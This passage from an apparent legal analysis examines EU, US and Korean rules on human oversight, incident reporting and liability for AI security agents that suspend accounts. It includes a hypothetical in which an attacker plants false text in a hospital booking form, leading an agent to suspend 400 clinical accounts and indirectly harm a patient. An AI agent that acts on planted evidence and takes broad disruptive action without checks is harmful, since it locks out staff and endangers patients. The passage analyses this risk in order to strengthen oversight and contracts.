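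Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action, and it requires confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification systems. A human-on-the-loop arrangement could therefore comply, but oversight has to match the system's risks and autonomy. A supplier would struggle to defend an agent that can lock out a whole company in seconds if restoring access takes days.

Oversight must also address "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Provoked lockouts are easy to foresee, but a court might not call them misuse of the system, because the attacker is an outsider who feeds the agent false evidence. A safe mode that keeps the milder actions would meet the stop-button requirement better than a switch that halts all protection.

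The article requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on suppliers neglects how design and context cause the bias. Bono's phishing trial supports this criticism, since many analysts accepted a false verdict even though they had been warned that some verdicts were wrong.

A buyer can ask for the same features in an agent that is not high-risk. The Commission's draft guidelines note that organisations may require compliance with the high-risk rules in their purchasing contracts.

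### Security and reporting duties under NIS2

A lockout is more likely to fall under NIS2, a European Union cybersecurity directive that member states implement through national law. NIS2 covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health, and companies that sell managed security services.

These organisations must take proportionate measures against security risks, including incident handling, business continuity, supplier security, checks on whether the measures work and, where appropriate, emergency communication systems. This list neither requires nor forbids automatic containment. But an organisation that gives an agent broad authority without a tested way to restore access would find it hard to show that it had planned for continuity.

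Senior managers must approve the measures and oversee their implementation, and national law must make it possible to hold them liable for breaches. They should therefore know which actions the agent can take without approval and how many people one mistake could lock out.

An organisation must report an incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption to its services, financial loss, or considerable damage to others. The directive defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, so a self-inflicted lockout can count even without an attacker. The deadlines are:

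- **Within 24 hours of becoming aware:** an early warning that states, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects a malicious act.
- **Within 72 hours:** a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and impact.
- **Within a month of that notification:** a final report that covers the likely cause and the remedies. If the incident is still going on, the organisation sends a progress report instead and the final report later.

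Reporting an incident does not by itself increase the organisation's liability. If the organisation cannot tell within the first 24 hours whether a faulty update or forged evidence caused the lockout, it can report what it suspects and correct it in the later notification.

### Automatic suspension of a person's account

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have a legal effect on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. Suspending an office worker's account for ten minutes probably does not meet this test, but it might be met if a suspension costs a freelancer a week's income.

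Such a decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Recital 71 mentions the security and reliability of a service as a purpose for which legislation may authorise automated decisions. NIS2's general duty to manage security risks is probably too vague to count as that authorisation. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

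Adding a reviewer who approves everything does not avoid Article 22. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. For a response agent, the share of its unjustified requests that reviewers refuse would be useful evidence of whether their involvement is real.

The rule is stricter for people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery couriers. Under the European Union's Platform Work Directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate their accounts, even for security reasons. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

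A delivery platform's agent should therefore not suspend a courier's account by itself, even if an intruder is using it. The agent could still log everyone out of the account and require a second factor, which probably does not restrict the account in the legal sense. If a person then suspends the account, the platform must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. Couriers can ask for a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. If it cannot correct an unlawful decision, it must offer compensation.

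### US guidance and Korean law

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and most federal advice on automated response is voluntary for private companies. NIST's incident response recommendations, SP 800-61 Revision 3 (April 2025), allow containment by security software as well as by staff and do not generally require human approval.

NIST's catalogue of security controls includes an optional control, SI-4(7), that calls for a system to notify staff of suspicious events and take the "least-disruptive actions" that will end them. These actions can include asking a person to respond. NIST's guidance becomes mandatory when a law, policy or contract requires it, as with its login limits for US government services.

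In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies published voluntary principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies recommend human oversight and failsafe mechanisms, and advise against letting language models make safety decisions. A company could reasonably conclude that an agent should not isolate a pump controller without approval.

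The security rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, also requires American hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic patient records in an emergency. If a hospital's agent can suspend every account that opens those records, the hospital needs a way to bypass the agent.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It regulates "high-impact" AI, which can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as energy, drinking water and healthcare. Companies that provide it must manage its risks, protect users and arrange for people to supervise it, but the Act does not require a person to approve each action.

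The Korean list includes healthcare, and the Act has no direct equivalent of the EU's exclusion for cybersecurity components. An agent that can lock doctors out of patient records might therefore qualify as high-impact, even though its purpose is to protect computers. A company that is unsure can ask the science ministry for a ruling.

### A hospital locked out by forged evidence

Suppose a large private hospital in the EU pays an outside security provider to run a vendor's response agent. At 02:10 on a Monday, an attacker types false text into the hospital's online booking form. The agent reads the text in a log, takes it as proof that intruders have stolen staff passwords, and suspends 400 clinical accounts.

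The vendor's default settings include no action cap. The provider's only night analyst is dealing with another customer and doesn't stop the agent. Staff notice the lockout at 02:30 but cannot open medication records until 08:30. In the meantime, a nurse who cannot see a patient's allergy record gives the patient the wrong drug.

The attacker is the obvious person to hold responsible. EU law requires member states to make it a crime to seriously disrupt a computer system by intentionally entering data without the right to do so, which can cover an attacker who never broke in. But investigators may never identify the attacker, and a convicted attacker may have no money to pay compensation.

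#### The hospital

The hospital keeps its duties under NIS2 even though another company runs its security. The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 81 to 90* states that organisations must secure the systems they use, even when they outsource the security. This lockout would almost certainly be a significant incident, so the hospital must send its early warning by 02:30 on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 02:30 on Thursday.

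An organisation that wrongly locks users out of personal data must probably notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, treats a temporary loss of access to personal data as a possible data breach. Its guidelines give the example of a hospital that has to cancel operations because critical patient data is unavailable.

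The patient's claim against the hospital depends on national law, which usually asks whether the hospital took reasonable care. The hospital would have a stronger defence if it could show that it had approved the agent's authority, rehearsed a lockout and kept allergy records available offline. It would struggle to argue that the loss of its computers was unforeseeable, since the CrowdStrike outage disrupted hundreds of US hospitals in 2024.

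#### The vendor

The patient may also have a claim against the vendor. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim even if a third party, such as an attacker, contributed to the harm.

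The patient would have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury. An agent that accepts text from a public form as proof of password theft, and then suspends 400 accounts without a cap, may well lack the safety people are entitled to expect. The vendor could reply that the hospital or the provider ignored its instructions to set a cap. An agent sold before the new rules start to apply falls under the older rules, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether those cover software.

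The hospital cannot recover its lost income under the directive, which compensates only individuals and only for certain kinds of harm. The hospital has to rely on its contract with the vendor or on national negligence law.

#### The security provider

As a managed security company, the provider has its own duties under NIS2. Whether it also owes the hospital money depends mainly on what it promised in the contract. The provider broke the contract if it guaranteed that an analyst would answer within ten minutes at night, but if it promised monitoring only during office hours, the hospital accepted having no monitoring at night.

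Responsibility also depends on who controlled the settings. The provider has a good defence if the hospital insisted on automatic suspension against its advice, but a poor one if the provider switched the feature on without asking. All three parties will therefore need records of who changed which setting, what evidence the agent used, and when somebody tried to stop it. SecODD's proposed records of overrides and staff response times would help establish these facts. In a product liability case, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and may presume that the product was defective if the vendor refuses.

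### What contracts decide

Liability caps can leave the hospital with most of its losses. Suppose the lockout costs it €3 million, and its contracts limit the provider's liability to €200,000 and the vendor's to €100,000. If both caps are valid, the hospital recovers at most €300,000, a tenth of its loss. National law may set a cap aside, for example after gross negligence. The vendor cannot use its contract with the hospital to limit the patient's product liability claim.

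The dispute between Delta Air Lines and CrowdStrike shows how much a liability cap can matter. Delta put its losses at $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that the contract limited the company's liability to less than $10 million. In May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue most of its claims, including one for gross negligence, but did not decide whether CrowdStrike was liable.

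| Question | What EU or national law settles | What the contract can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports the lockout? | The hospital, with a first warning within 24 hours | How quickly the provider must alert the hospital |
| Who answers to the regulator? | The hospital and its managers for the hospital's security; the provider for its own | Who runs each control and keeps the records |
| Which actions need approval? | Very little, except for platform workers' accounts and some significant decisions about individuals | The permitted actions, action caps and response times |
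| Who compensates the patient? | The hospital if it was negligent; the vendor if the product was defective | Whether one company reimburses another |
| Who bears the hospital's lost income? | General rules on contracts and negligence, which differ by country | Liability caps, exclusions and insurance |

Before an organisation lets a security agent act, it should negotiate a contract that names the people who can stop the agent at any hour, requires the vendor to give notice before adding new powers, and guarantees the organisation access to the agent's logs after an incident. The contract should also require the vendor to take part in lockout rehearsals, including those at night.
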